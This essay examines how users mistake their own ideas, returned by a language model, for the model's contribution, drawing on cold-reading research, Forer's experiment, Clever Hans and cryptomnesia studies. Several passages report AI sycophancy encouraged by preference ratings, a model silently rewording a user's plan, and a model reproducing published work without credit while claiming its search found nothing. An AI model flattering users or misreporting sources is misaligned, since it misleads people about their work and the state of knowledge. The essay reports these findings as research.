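# Telling an AI's own contribution apart from a user's ideas reflected back

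## What does it mean for an AI to hand a user's idea back?

People who work on a problem with a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, type in what they know and suspect and get fluent text back. Some of the ideas in that text are the model's contribution, but others came from the user a few lines or a few weeks earlier, and the user may not recognise them. Research in psychology and computer science is relevant to telling the two apart. Psychologists have studied how people lose track of where an idea came from, and how cold readers (fortune-tellers and others who persuade strangers that they know about them) exploit this. Computer scientists have built methods for tracing an answer to its inputs.

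The running example here is an invented exchange. A researcher tells a model that algal blooms in a lake follow heavy road salting by about two years, and asks whether the salt kills the tiny animals that graze on algae. The model replies that this is plausible and calls it "delayed trophic release", explaining that salt reduces the number of grazers, which lets the algae multiply. It then suggests another explanation. Salty water is dense and settles at the bottom, where it may cause the sediment to release phosphorus, which feeds algae. Weeks later, the researcher tells a colleague that the AI found both explanations.

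The model found at most one of the two explanations. The grazing explanation is a reflected idea, one that the user had already supplied and the model returned in new words or under a new name. The phosphorus explanation is an added idea, one that the user had neither stated nor hinted at.

Both terms describe what happened in the conversation, not whether an idea is true or new to science. Neither idea in the lake example is new. Van Meter and Swan (2014), in *Road Salts as Environmental Constraints in Urban Pond Food Webs*, added road salt to 600-litre tanks of pond life and found that it changed the community of grazing animals. According to *Road Salt versus Urban Snow Effects on Lake Microbial Communities*, recent studies suggest that algae respond to salt mostly through those animals. The University of Waterloo's *Do road salts trigger eutrophication?* describes the phosphorus route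 in Lake Wilcox, where salt strengthened the layering of the water, cut the bottom water off from the air, sped up the loss of oxygen there and so increased the role of phosphorus from the sediment. The model in the example also skipped a step, since sediment experiments in a report to Minnesota's natural resources commission, LCCMR, found that phosphorus release depends strongly on oxygen rather than on salt concentration.

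### An idea and its wording

Two phrasings express the same idea, as the term is used here, if the same facts would count for and against both. "Salt kills the grazers and the algae bloom" and "delayed trophic release" meet this test, since a healthy population of grazers in a salted lake would count equally against both. The new name adds very little to what the researcher had written. "Delayed" repeats the two-year gap, "trophic" (to do with feeding) repeats the grazing, and "release" spells out what the question already implied, that algae flourish once the grazers are gone. The name doesn't explain why the gap should last two years, which is the odd part of the observation, given that algae multiply within days. A good term can still be useful because it makes a hunch easier to discuss. But supplying the term earns credit only for the wording, and the researcher's remark to the colleague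 was about who found the explanation.

*The AI Memory Gap* (Zindulka, Goller and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that separated coming up with an idea from writing it out. Participants first produced ideas of a few keywords each, alone or with a chatbot, and then turned each idea into a sentence, again alone or with the chatbot. One participant's unaided idea for dividing up a group essay was "each writes a paragraph". The sentence written with the chatbot had each student take responsibility for one paragraph, to ensure equal contribution and a cohesive essay. This version is longer and sounds more considered, but the proposal is still the participant's.

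New wording can also hide ideas taken from other people. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, asked 13 experts to look for borrowed methods in 50 research proposals and papers written by language models. In 24 per cent of the documents, the experts found a method that matched earlier work step for step, or that took a significant part of its substance from a few earlier papers without credit, and the researchers who wrote the earlier work confirmed the match. The documents with the closest matches had passed an automated plagiarism check.

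Rewording can also change an idea without anyone noticing. In *Trace Mutation in Human-LLM Dialogue*, Bensen (2026) reports a coding session in which the user put off unifying some code until later. The model appeared to agree, but restated the plan as one with "no 'later we'll unify'". The evidence is thin (two cases from Bensen's own sessions, and nobody else checked how they were classified), but one clear case is enough to show that a model's summary is a poor substitute for what the user typed.

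### How an answer depends on the conversation

A language model writes in small pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word. At every step it computes a probability for each possible next token, given all the text so far, and selects one, usually from among the likelier ones. Let x stand for everything the model has to go on and y₁, y₂, …, yₙ for the tokens of an answer. The probability of the whole answer y is then

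p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁).

Since x appears in every factor, changing x can change all of them. When x includes the question of whether salt kills the grazers, the model is far more likely to give an answer about grazers than when x includes only the question of why blooms follow salting. The grazing idea's presence in the answer is therefore weak evidence that the model would have come up with it unprompted.

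The contents of x go well beyond the latest message. Anthropic's *Context windows*, a guide for developers, describes the text a model can refer to while answering as its "working memory", distinct from its training text. At each turn this includes the whole earlier conversation and the new message, although a chat product may drop the oldest text when space runs out. A remark in the second message can therefore still affect the thirtieth answer, as can the model's own earlier replies. *Tokengeist* (2026) points out that in longer projects an answer may rest on user instructions, the model's earlier summaries and the output of software tools, spread over many turns.

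An AI may draw on a user's earlier chats even when the user opens a new one. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and connected email among the material ChatGPT may use, and adds that the sources shown under an answer may not include everything that shaped it. *Dreaming*, OpenAI's 2026 announcement of a newer version of the feature, says the aim is for conversations to start "from shared context rather than from scratch". If the lake researcher had mentioned the grazers in a chat in March and left them out of a question in October, ChatGPT could still bring them up in its answer, and they would look like an independent discovery.

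Training can also make a model more likely to hand a user's idea back. After learning from a large body of text, chat models are trained further on people's comparisons of answers, which makes the kinds of answers people prefer more likely. Raters may well prefer to hear that they are right. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for models that serve users' well-being, argues that when ratings reward affirmation, models become more likely to echo what users believe. The tendency to agree with or flatter a user at the expense of accuracy is called sycophancy.

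The ratings only partly support this account. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, scored how agreeable the preferred and rejected answers were in three collections of human ratings. Ties were the most common result in all three, but the preferred answer was more often the more agreeable one than the less agreeable one, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. The margin was often largest where the user was right. On false moral or interpersonal claims, it favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points in one collection and the less agreeable answer by 2.3 points in another. Information about the user also affected agreement. Across 14 models, placing a matching user profile just before the question raised the rate of unwarranted agreement by about 7 points.

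This doesn't make the model's reply about the lake sycophantic, because the grazing idea was reasonable and the model was right to say so. Reflection and sycophancy overlap, but a model can reflect a correct idea without being sycophantic, and it can also flatter a user by adding new arguments for the user's mistake.

### Where an idea in an answer can come from

An idea in an answer has five possible sources:

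- the prompt, including files, instructions and remembered chats that come with it
- hints that the user gives later in the conversation
- the user's choice among several answers
- other people's work, which reaches the model through its training data or through search results
- a new step by the model

The grazing idea came from the prompt. Suppose the model had first blamed fertiliser, the researcher had then asked, "could it be something in the bottom water?", and only then had the model proposed phosphorus. The phosphorus idea would no longer count as purely added, because the researcher had hinted at where to look. In a 2023 column for Communications of the ACM, the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati warned that a person who knows the right answer and keeps prompting until the model reaches it may be steering the model without meaning to, and that credit for the result then belongs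 to the person. This warning doesn't depend on the column's other claim, now outdated by later models, that language models cannot reason or plan.

Choice is harder to see, because the user need not write anything. Suppose the model had listed eight possible causes and the researcher, who had oxygen readings from the lake bed, had picked phosphorus. The model would have supplied the idea and the researcher would have judged it to be the right one, but people would probably say afterwards that the AI said it was phosphorus. In *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions*, Kim, Mindel and colleagues (2026) draw a related distinction between direct contribution, where one party states a requirement for the work, and indirect influence, where one party does something that leads the other to state it. The kinds of influence they found in real conversations include offering options for the other side to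 pick from and asking for a recommendation. The user and the model can each influence the other, and the finished text does not record it. *When No One Owns the Judgment* (2026) makes the same point about suggestions and clarifying questions, which can change a person's goals before any of the final text exists.

Other people's work is the most likely source of the phosphorus idea, given how much of it was already in print. If the model searched for papers before answering, someone can examine what the search returned. *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs* (2026) did this by removing the supplied papers one at a time and measuring how the model's predictions for the text of an idea changed. When asked afterwards for its sources, the model included the most influential paper for 78 per cent of the parts of its ideas, so its account was informative but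 incomplete. Training data is much harder to examine. *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism* (2026) describes how this can lead to a false claim of discovery. A model reproduces a published result without attribution and, when asked, reports that it could not find the result by searching. The user then declares the result new.

The remaining source is a new step, in which the model derives or combines something that neither the user nor any available text supplied. Showing that the model took such a step requires ruling out the other four sources, and a single idea can draw on several sources at once.

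### Overcrediting and undercrediting

Overcrediting means giving the AI more credit for an idea than its contribution warrants, and undercrediting means giving it less. The lake researcher overcredits the model for the grazing explanation. If the researcher had told the colleague, "I suspected the sediment all along", that would have been undercrediting.

Both errors occurred in the experiment by Zindulka and colleagues. A week after the writing sessions, participants saw their sentences again and said whether each underlying idea had come from them alone or with AI support. They were right about 92 per cent of the time when they had produced both the idea and the sentence unaided. Accuracy fell to 64 per cent when the idea was theirs but the chatbot had helped with the sentence, because they wrongly credited the AI with a part in the idea. It was only 38 per cent when the chatbot had helped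 with the idea but they had written the sentence alone, and most people claimed the idea as their own. Participants were more likely to say that AI had contributed to an idea if the chatbot had helped with the sentence, whether or not it had helped with the idea. When it had helped with both, they claimed the idea as theirs alone only about 21 per cent of the time.

Giving an AI too much credit for an idea can distort a user's beliefs about the world as well as about authorship, because a reflected idea looks like a second opinion. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models a person who treats information shared with an AI as if it were independent, and so counts it twice. When the overlap is moderate and the AI is weak, that person does better without the AI. The size of the mistake depends on how readily the model would have agreed with a wrong idea. Suppose, with invented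 numbers, that the researcher gives the grazing explanation a 50 per cent chance of being right. If a colleague would endorse it 90 per cent of the time if it were right and 20 per cent if it were wrong, the colleague's endorsement raises that chance to about 82 per cent. If a model would endorse it 90 per cent of the time if it were right and 80 per cent if it were wrong, the model's endorsement raises it to only about 53 per cent.

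Asking a model who had an idea is not a reliable way to find out. In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026) gave six open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, a series of word pairs. The user supplied the second word of some pairs and the model made up the second word of the others. Questioned after a delay and without feedback, the models correctly identified the source of 76 per cent of the user's words but only 38 per cent of their own. The typical mistake was to credit the user with the model's words. These were small or older models by the standards of late 2026, and stronger ones may do better.

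One has to look at the particular case to tell whether a user has given the AI too much or too little credit. Models in 2026 do produce original results, in mathematics and other fields, so a user who credits the AI with a discovery may be right. But a user's impression is not enough to establish that a result is original. The forum post *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn’t real* describes a growing number of people who wrongly believed they had made an important discovery with a model's help.

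## How do cold readers get credit for what their clients tell them?

Clients of fortune-tellers often make the lake researcher's mistake. They tell a stranger about their lives, hear it back in other words, and go home impressed by how much the stranger knew. Cold reading is the skill of creating that impression. In *Cold Reading* (1977), the American psychologist Ray Hyman wrote instructions for it because he wanted people to try it and see how easily it convinces.

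### The method, step by step

The simplest kind of cold reading takes almost no skill. The reader memorises a stock reading, a string of statements general enough to fit nearly anyone, and delivers it as if it were about this client. The reader might say that the client has "a great deal of unused capacity" or has found it unwise to be too frank with others. Hyman says this works because people are more alike than different, the same turning points (work, marriage, children, old age) cause most of their troubles, and most clients come wanting someone to listen to a worry about love, money or health. A reader who knows several stock readings can choose one to suit a young single woman or a pensioner.

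A better reader also sizes the client up. Clothes, jewellery, hands and speech reveal a lot about a person's money and work, and the reader can guess much of the rest from general knowledge of what such people worry about. Hyman retells a story by the magician John Mulholland about a woman of around thirty who visited a reader in the 1930s. She wore expensive jewellery, a wedding band, a cheap black dress and shoes of a kind then sold to people with foot trouble. The reader concluded that her husband had recently died and left her poor, that she now had a job that kept her on her feet, and that she wanted to accept a proposal of marriage but felt guilty about doing so this soon. According to Mulholland, all of this was correct. A magician's anecdote can't show how often such inferences succeed, but it does show that a cold reader may contribute something, as this one did by inferring the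 woman's guilt from the clues she supplied.

Next, the reader mentions broad kinds of trouble and watches the client's eyes, hands and posture for signs that a guess is close. A palm reader can narrow the guesses faster by saying that time is limited and asking whether to start with the heart line (love), the fate line (work and money), the head line (personal problems) or the health line. The client's choice reveals what concerns them. Readers also use fishing, phrasing a statement as a question and waiting for a reply. Clients often answer and then add more.

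Hyman (2012), in *Manual for Cold Reading Workshop*, describes an opening he used on a radio phone-in. He would tell callers he had the impression that they, or someone close to them, had made or were considering an important career change. One woman replied at once, "That's my son!" He guessed, correctly, that she had doubts about the son's move, and built the rest of the reading on that. Such an opening usually fits because it covers so many people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that any one person has a 15 per cent chance of having recently changed career or considering it, and that the caller counts eight people as close. If the nine people's chances are independent, the chance that at least one of them fits is 1 − 0.85⁹, or about 77 per cent.

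By now many clients have dropped their guard and tell the reader what is wrong. The reader listens, lets some time pass, and then gives the information back as if it were insight. Hyman writes that clients "invariably" leave without realising that they supplied it themselves. He once watched a tea-leaf reading in which the client did about 75 per cent of the talking. Afterwards she insisted that she had not said a word, and she praised the reader for telling her things that she had said herself.

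"Invariably" is too strong for evidence from one remarkable client and long experience of the trade, but studies of real sittings support part of the account. The sociologist Robin Wooffitt (2000) examined recordings of mediums, psychics and tarot readers and found a recurring sequence: the psychic offers some information without saying where it comes from, the sitter accepts it, and the two then attribute it to a paranormal source. According to Enoksen and Dickerson (2018), earlier research had found that mediums often phrase their claims as questions, that sitters typically confirm them, and that the confirmation makes the medium look knowledgeable. These findings show how psychics and mediums get credit during a sitting, but not what sitters remember a week later.

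### The client's share of the work

Hyman says the most crucial advice for readers is to win the client's cooperation in advance. The reader explains that success depends as much on the client as on the reader, that language is imprecise, and that the client should therefore translate the reader's statements into terms that fit their own life. If the reading then fails, the reader can blame the client. More importantly, clients who accept this role search their memories for something that matches the statements, and they usually find it.

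Clients later remember a reading as the specific events they matched to it, so the reader gets credit for much more than the reader said. Suppose a reader mentions only a family disagreement over money. The client thinks of her brother and the sale of their mother's house, and that evening she tells a friend that the reader knew about the house.

An experiment by Hyman and his colleagues supports this indirectly, though he reports no direct test with clients. Volunteers formed an impression of an imaginary person as either friendly or miserly, then all read the same further description, which included the word "charitable". On a later memory test, people with the friendly impression ticked "generous", which had not appeared, as often as "charitable". People with the miserly impression did not confuse the two, presumably because they had taken "charitable" to mean giving money away for the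 tax deduction. The volunteers who confused the words had remembered the meaning they gave the description but not its wording.

People can find meaning even in random answers. The sociologist Harold Garfinkel asked ten undergraduates to describe a personal problem to a supposed counsellor in the next room, then ask yes-or-no questions. The answers had been set beforehand using a table of random numbers. According to Hyman, all ten found the advice thoughtful, including the answers that surprised them.

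Psychologists call what these students did subjective validation, which means judging a statement accurate because one can find personal meaning in it. The psychologist David Marks, whose work Hyman summarises, used the idea to explain why experiments on remote viewing (the supposed ability to see distant places with the mind) impressed the people who took part. When Marks tried to repeat those experiments, he and his volunteers saw remarkable likenesses between the volunteers' descriptions and the places they had been trying to see. But judges who had to match the descriptions to the places did no better than chance, and they were often just as sure that a description matched a different place.

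### Why a client's agreement proves so little

A nightclub handwriting analyst told the psychologist Bertram Forer that his readings were scientific because his clients confirmed them. Forer replied that a psychologist could do as well blindfolded. He tells the story in *The Fallacy of Personal Validation*, the 1949 paper that reports his best-known experiment.

The 39 students in Forer's introductory psychology class filled in a questionnaire about their hobbies, reading, hopes and ambitions. A week later, each received a typed personality description with their name on it. All 39 descriptions contained the same 13 statements, most of which Forer had taken from a newsstand astrology book. On a scale from 0 (poor) to 5 (perfect), the students rated how well the questionnaire revealed personality and how well the description captured their own. They then marked each statement as true, false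 or uncertain.

The students gave the description a mean rating of 4.26, and 16 called it perfect. On average they accepted 10.2 of the 13 statements. After collecting the papers, Forer read out the first statement and asked who had something similar. Every hand went up, and the class burst into laughter.

The students were right about many of the statements. For example, 38 of the 39 accepted "You have a tendency to be critical of yourself", which is probably true of most people. But they were wrong to treat this as evidence that the questionnaire worked. Suppose a student thinks it equally likely that the questionnaire works and that it doesn't, and that a working one would always produce statements the student accepts. If 38 people in 39 would accept the statement anyway, accepting it should raise the student's confidence from 50 per cent to less than 51. In practice, the students' faith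 in the questionnaire had no measurable connection with how many statements they accepted. The most critical student accepted only five and gave the description a 2, but gave the questionnaire a 4.

Forer used the term "personal validation" for checking a description by asking the person it describes. He concluded that the procedure is fallacious because it assumes that people can judge themselves objectively and know enough about others to compare. He also thought it more likely to mislead when people judge a whole description than when they judge one statement at a time. His experiment had no comparison group, so it cannot separate the reasons the students agreed, but it does show that people may agree this strongly with a description that contains no information about them as individuals.

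In 1955 Norman Sundberg compared real personality descriptions with fake ones. Forty-four students took the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, a standard personality test, and two psychologists experienced with it wrote a description of each student from the results. Each student then saw their own description beside a fake one made of general statements. Only 18 chose the real description as the better likeness, and only 20 could tell which one the psychologists had written for them. In his 1977 article, Hyman took this as a sign that general statements are more persuasive than tailored ones. In his 2012 manual, he more cautiously calls both results consistent with chance. That is the better reading, because if all 44 students had guessed, a split at least as uneven as 18 to 26 would still occur nearly three times in ten. The sounder finding is that the students couldn't recognise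 their own descriptions, and Susan Blackmore got a similar result when she asked people to pick out their own Tarot reading from a group.

### What makes people accept a description

The Barnum effect is the tendency to accept general statements as descriptions of one's own personality. Psychologists named it after P. T. Barnum, a circus owner who aimed to have a little something for everybody. In *The 'Barnum Effect' in Personality Assessment*, Dickson and Kelly (1985) reviewed about thirty-five years of experiments, which repeatedly found the effect. They argued that people accept many of these statements because the statements are true of them and because they have nothing to compare the statements with, and they rejected the common view that the effect shows gullibility.

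Believing that a description is personal makes people rate it higher. Several experiments found that people rated the same text higher when it was labeled "for you" than when it was labeled "true of people in general". Two others found no significant difference, although their results mostly leaned the same way. In an experiment by C. R. Snyder that Hyman reports, everyone received the same horoscope, but supplying more information about their birth date made people rate it as more accurate. Those who heard that it was generally true gave it 3.24 out of 5, those who had first supplied their year and month of birth gave it 3.76, and those who had also supplied the day gave it 4.38.

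It is less clear whether people think such a description fits them alone. In some studies they rated it as truer of themselves than of others. But when Greene asked students directly in 1977 whether it described them as unique individuals, they said it was accurate but would suit their classmates equally well. Dickson and Kelly suggest that people may draw this distinction only when a question prompts them to.

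There is also strong evidence that people accept flattering descriptions more readily than unflattering ones. The only study to find otherwise used an indirect measure that may have been too crude to detect the difference. The reason is harder to establish, because making a statement more flattering can also change how many people it is true of. *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction* (2024) reports a similar bias towards positive content in fictitious predictions that people believed came from an AI. However, in experiments at Harvard in the 1950s, Hyman and his students got the highest acceptance from a mixture of about 75 per cent desirable statements that sounded specific and 25 per cent undesirable ones that sounded general. The undesirable statements seemed to make the rest more believable.

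The findings on prestige are mixed. Hyman tells would-be cold readers that clients will accept even an inaccurate reading from someone with prestige. Dickson and Kelly found that the source's status generally made little difference. In one experiment, people gave the same mean rating of 4.6 whether they thought a clinical psychologist or a graduate student had interpreted their test. However, people accepted unfavourable descriptions more readily from someone of high status. It also made little difference whether the description seemed to come from a computer or a person.

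The method's reputation may matter more than the reputation of the person using it. In another of the Harvard experiments, half the students believed that their sketch came from an astrologer and half that it came from a new test, the "Harvard Basic Personality Profile". The two groups agreed equally with the individual statements, but students who thought the sketch came from the test rated it significantly higher as a whole. Across the wider literature, though, the type of test had only a weak effect.

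Most of these experiments gave university students a written description, with no conversation, so they explain the stock reading much better than the later steps of a cold reading, when the client responds. Dickson and Kelly listed the effects of cold reading among the subjects that still needed research.

### Readers who deceive themselves

A reader can do all of this without being dishonest. Hyman did not believe in palmistry when he started reading palms as a teenager to earn money. But his clients often confirmed the quite specific claims in the palmistry books, such as that a break one-third of the way along the head line meant a serious condition of the head or brain at around the age of 30. After a few years, their confirmations had made him a firm believer.

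Then Stanley Jaks, a professional mentalist (a stage performer of apparent mind-reading), suggested that Hyman tell clients the opposite of what their palm lines indicated. Hyman tried this with a few clients, and they were as satisfied as before. If clients had been recognising something true in the lines, the reversed readings should have satisfied them less. The test was informal, since Hyman knew which readings he had reversed and he reports no ratings. But he had believed in palmistry because his clients agreed with his readings, and he now knew that he could get the same agreement with reversed ones.

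Hyman later described how reader and client can mislead each other. The client's satisfaction strengthens the reader's belief in the method, and a reader who believes in the method is more convincing to the next client. Clients may still believe in a reading after the reader explains how it was done. Hyman once read for two women on a television programme and then told them his method. They accepted that he had picked up clues and made educated guesses, but insisted that he had been too accurate for that to explain everything.

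### Two channels

Roe and Roxburgh (2013), in *An Overview of Cold Reading Strategies*, argue that cold reading covers several independent strategies, including general statements, fishing and gathering information before the client arrives. Readers can get credit whether or not the client had already supplied the specific content when they spoke, so working out who supplied an idea depends on which of the two happened.

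One way cold readers get credit is by making a general statement that the client then makes specific. When Hyman told his caller that someone close to her might be changing career, he did not know she had a son. She supplied that detail to make sense of his remark. If she later remembers that the man on the radio knew about her son, she is crediting him with something he never said.

The other way readers get credit is by repeating specific information that the client gave them earlier. Suppose the caller had begun by saying that her son had left a bank to open a restaurant and that she feared for his savings. If the reader had told her ten minutes later that a young man in her family was giving up security for a risky venture, that would have repeated what she had said in vaguer words.

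Only the returned news is strictly a reflected idea, because only in that case did the client supply the idea before the reader said it. The remark about someone close to the caller is also a different idea from the news that her son had changed career, since a daughter's new job would have confirmed the remark too. Hyman's comparison of the reader to a mirror, which gives back to clients what they have put in, therefore suits returned information better than general statements.

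General statements still shift credit to the reader, because the client finds the match and then treats it as something the reader knew. A reader can also mix guesses with the client's own information within seconds. Once the caller had said "That's my son!", anything the reader repeated about the son's career change was reflected back to her. The reader's suggestion that she had doubts about the change was a guess, since she had not yet said so, although the reader may have heard doubt in her voice.

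When a cold reader repeats something the client said earlier, anyone can use a recording to compare the client's words with the reader's. When the reader makes a general statement, there may be no earlier words to find, because the client may have filled in the detail silently. The recording can then show only that the reader never mentioned the detail, and we still have to ask how many other people the statement would have fitted.

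## Why do people fail to recognise their own contribution?

A cold reader's client understandably fails to recognise her own information, because she hears it from someone else, later and in different words. More strangely, some people produce an answer with their own hands and sincerely believe that it came from somebody else.

In 1904 Wilhelm von Osten exhibited Clever Hans, a horse in Germany that seemed to answer questions by tapping a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst later showed that the horse was watching its trainer. Von Osten leaned forward slightly after a question and straightened up once Hans had reached the right number of taps. He didn't know he was doing this, and he vehemently denied it even after hearing how it worked.

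Facilitated communication raises the same puzzle, with more serious consequences. The teacher Rosemary Crossley devised it for people who have difficulty communicating because of autism, cerebral palsy or another condition. A facilitator steadies the person's hand at a keyboard and tries not to influence the typing. People who had never spoken seemed to write long reports this way, until controlled tests showed that the words came from the facilitators. Hundreds of facilitators had believed otherwise, and they are unlikely to have all been lying. ScienceNordic's *Ouija board study highlights ineffective treatment for autism* describes one of them, Janyce Boynton, who was convinced that she was helping a student with severe autism report abuse by the student's parents. The authorities took the girl and her brother from their home, but Boynton had made up the accusations without knowing it.

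*Clever Hands* (Wegner, Fuller and Sparrow, 2003) separates action production from action projection. Action production is typing sensible answers while trying not to contribute any. Action projection is attributing one's own action to another agent, as when the facilitator thinks that the client typed the answers. The first two experiments tested production alone, and the other three tested both.

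### Answering without meaning to

In the first experiment, 64 Harvard students heard 28 yes-or-no questions and pressed a key to answer each one. Twenty were easy (does a triangle have three sides?) and eight were hard (did Alfred Hitchcock eat meat?). The students were told to answer as randomly as possible, which meant keeping their own knowledge out of the answers, as facilitators are also told to do. "Yes" was correct for half the questions of each kind, so random answers would have been right about half the time. The students got 82 per cent of the easy questions right and 54 per cent of the hard ones.

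Participants had a fair idea that what they knew was influencing their answers. On average they guessed that they had got 70 per cent of all the questions right, close to the true figure of 74. Their guess was well above chance, although Polito (2018), in *Hypnosis and automatic behaviours*, describes their estimates as very close to it. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people struggle to keep what they know out of their answers, but much weaker evidence that they fail to notice this.

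In the second experiment, some of the 60 students could win $50 for the most random answers, and all of them had to answer the second half of the questions within two seconds. Neither made a significant difference, and the students still did better on easy questions (65 per cent correct) than on hard ones (54 per cent). The prize did affect how well they thought they had done. Students who could win it thought they had got 52 per cent right when they had got 64, whereas the others guessed 57 per cent and had got 60. Wanting to be random seems to have made people think they had succeeded.

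Wegner and colleagues suspected that people cannot control this tendency, though they acknowledged that an ineffective prize doesn't prove it. Their data give some reason for doubt, because 16 other students who first spent five minutes discussing how to answer randomly got only 64 per cent of the easy questions right.

A later replication, *Hypnotic Clever Hands* (Polito, Barnier and Connors, 2018), also suggests that the tendency can change. Sixty people who respond strongly to hypnosis took the quiz, then repeated it with hypnotic suggestions. A suggestion to answer at random had little effect, and Polito reports that these people answered most questions correctly while believing they had followed the instruction. But a suggestion modelled on the delusion that someone else controls one's movements brought the answers closer to random. The quiz involved no partner, so the replication supports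 the findings on production but does not show whether people would again credit a partner.

### Crediting a partner who did nothing

In the third experiment, 19 students at the University of Virginia each worked with a partner who posed as a fellow student but was helping the experimenters. The participant rested two fingers on keys marked yes and no, and the partner laid two fingers on top. Both wore headphones. The experimenter told participants to sense from tiny muscle movements which key the partner wanted to press, and not to answer the questions themselves. The partner heard only the question numbers and the words "Answer please", so had no answers to convey.

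Participants got 87 per cent of the easy questions right and 60 per cent of the hard ones. They then marked on a line how much each person had influenced the answers. On average, they attributed about 36 per cent of the influence to the partner, and six of the 19 attributed more than half. The correct figure was zero, which nobody chose.

That 36 per cent is probably a poor measure of how much credit people gave their partners for things they knew themselves. Half of the 50 questions were about the partner's life, such as whether the partner was a vegetarian, and participants gave a single rating for all 50. They may have been thinking mainly of the personal questions, which they knew little about. The correct answer was also at the very end of the line, so any careless mark counted as projection.

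The fourth experiment avoids much of this difficulty because it compared two groups who used the same scale. Before the task, 66 students watched one of two films cut from the same television documentary, one presenting facilitated communication as a widely accepted innovation and the other debunking it. Students who saw the favourable film attributed 41 per cent of the influence to the partner, compared with 24 per cent among those who saw the critical film. The films made no difference to how many questions students got right, but those who had seen the favourable film agreed more strongly that a pulse had come from the partner's finger just before they responded.

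The experimenters had told the sceptical group that the method might still work on people without disabilities, so giving the partner some credit was not unreasonable. The remaining 24 per cent therefore does not prove that even sceptics project their actions.

In the fifth experiment, 39 of 70 students never touched the partner, who sat facing away. These students tried to imagine what the partner would answer, and got 94 per cent of the easy questions right. They credited the partner with 32 per cent of the influence on their answers, even though there was no physical way for an answer to reach them. Students who touched the partner gave 43 per cent, a difference just short of statistical significance.

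In all three experiments, the number of easy questions people got right had almost no connection with how much influence they attributed to their partner. Their belief in the method predicted this far better, with a correlation of 0.80 in the third experiment (1 would be a perfect correlation).

### How people work out who did something

Wegner and colleagues argue that people infer what they have done from clues rather than knowing it directly, and that this inference is separate from the process that produces the action. People can look at whose hand moved, feel their own muscles, or remember having had the thought first. When two people's fingers share a key, looking helps little, and the feeling in their muscles is often too faint for them to tell who pressed it.

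Wegner and Wheatley argue in *Apparent Mental Causation* (1999) that people feel they caused something when the thought of it came just before it and matched what happened, and when nothing else was an obvious cause. In their example, someone looks at a tree on a windless day, thinks that a certain branch will move, and sees it move. After this happened a few times, most people would feel that they were somehow moving the branch, but the feeling would vanish if they noticed a lumberjack shaking the tree.

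A facilitator thinks of the right word and it appears, but the client's hand is on the keyboard and could have typed it. Credit then depends partly on who seems able to have acted, which would explain why the films changed whom students credited without changing the answers. The students may instead have reported what the film led them to think they ought to feel. Wegner and colleagues accept that their instructions and films created such pressure.

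They also suggest that the same confusion occurs in ordinary life when people see their own part as doing nothing, getting someone started, reacting or collaborating. For example, a parent helps a small child put on mittens, believes the child did it, and is puzzled the next day when the child can't. They did not test this illustration, but the lake researcher did something similar. Asking whether salt kills the grazers feels like getting the model started, although the question already contains the explanation.

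### Claiming what someone else contributed

People also make the opposite mistake of remembering another person's idea and taking it for their own, which is called cryptomnesia or unconscious plagiarism. In 1989 Alan Brown and Dana Murphy had groups of four students take turns naming examples of a category. Each student later tried to list only their own examples, and then to think of new ones. According to The Marginalian (2014), 75 per cent of the students included at least one of someone else's examples when listing their own, and 70 per cent did so when trying to think of new ones. The rate per answer was much lower, at 3 to 9 per cent according to Plagiarism Today's *Is Cryptomnesia Real?* (2018).

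People also plagiarise a computer's answers without realising it. In *Eliciting cryptomnesia* (1993), Marsh and Bower had people take turns with a "computer partner" to find words in puzzles. When these people later tried to recall the words they had found and to find new ones, they plagiarised substantially more than Brown and Murphy's students had.

People are more likely to mistake someone else's idea for their own after they have improved it. Perfect and Stark (2012), in *Unconscious Plagiarism in Recall*, asked groups of four to think of new uses for objects such as a brick in one experiment, and ways to improve student life in another. Participants then wrote down three improvements to some of the ideas, pictured others, and did nothing with the rest. A week later, they tried to recall the ideas they had come up with themselves. Among the recalled ideas that nobody had worked on, 16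 per cent were someone else's in the first experiment and 27 per cent in the second. The figure was between 36 and 42 per cent for ideas the participant had improved, while picturing an idea made no difference.

Perfect and Stark think that people remember the effort of producing an idea and take it as a sign that the idea was theirs. Improving someone else's idea leaves a similar memory, so people can mistake that idea for their own. The evidence is against vanity, the explanation that people adopt ideas because they have made them better or more useful to themselves. Improving an idea for an elderly person's use had the same effect as improving it for one's own, and in earlier work by the same group, people were no more likely to claim an idea after hearing that judges had rated it highly. A financial reward for avoiding the error did not remove the effect either.

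People make a related error when they estimate their share of joint work. In 1979 Michael Ross and Fiore Sicoly asked married couples how much responsibility each spouse had for household tasks such as making breakfast. The two spouses' shares added up to more than 100 per cent, so at least one of them must have claimed too much.

Spouses can both overestimate their share of a chore without boasting, if each remembers their own work better. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a couple take turns making breakfast, and each remembers 80 per cent of the mornings when they cooked but only 40 per cent of the mornings when the other did. If they judge by memory, each will claim 80 ÷ (80 + 40), or 67 per cent, of the cooking, and their claims will add up to 133 per cent. Kruger and Savitsky (2009), in *On the genesis of inflated (and deflated) judgments of responsibility*, found that people estimating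 their share concentrate on their own part and give less thought to what others did. They also concluded that overestimating one's share is less universal than psychologists had believed.

### What decides the direction

Part of the contrast comes from how researchers designed the experiments. A partner who hears no questions can receive too much credit but not too little. Brown and Murphy asked people to list their own answers, so the researchers could count the answers people took from others but not the ones they wrongly credited to others.

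*Giving and stealing ideas in memory* (Hollins, Lange and colleagues, 2016) measured how often people claim a partner's ideas as their own and how often they credit their own ideas to a partner. Pairs of people took turns naming examples of categories such as fruit and sports. Some participants later listed their own answers and others listed their partner's. After a week, 13 per cent of the items in the "own" lists had come from the partner, while 31 per cent of the items in the "partner" lists had come from the participant, so by this measure people gave away more ideas than they took.

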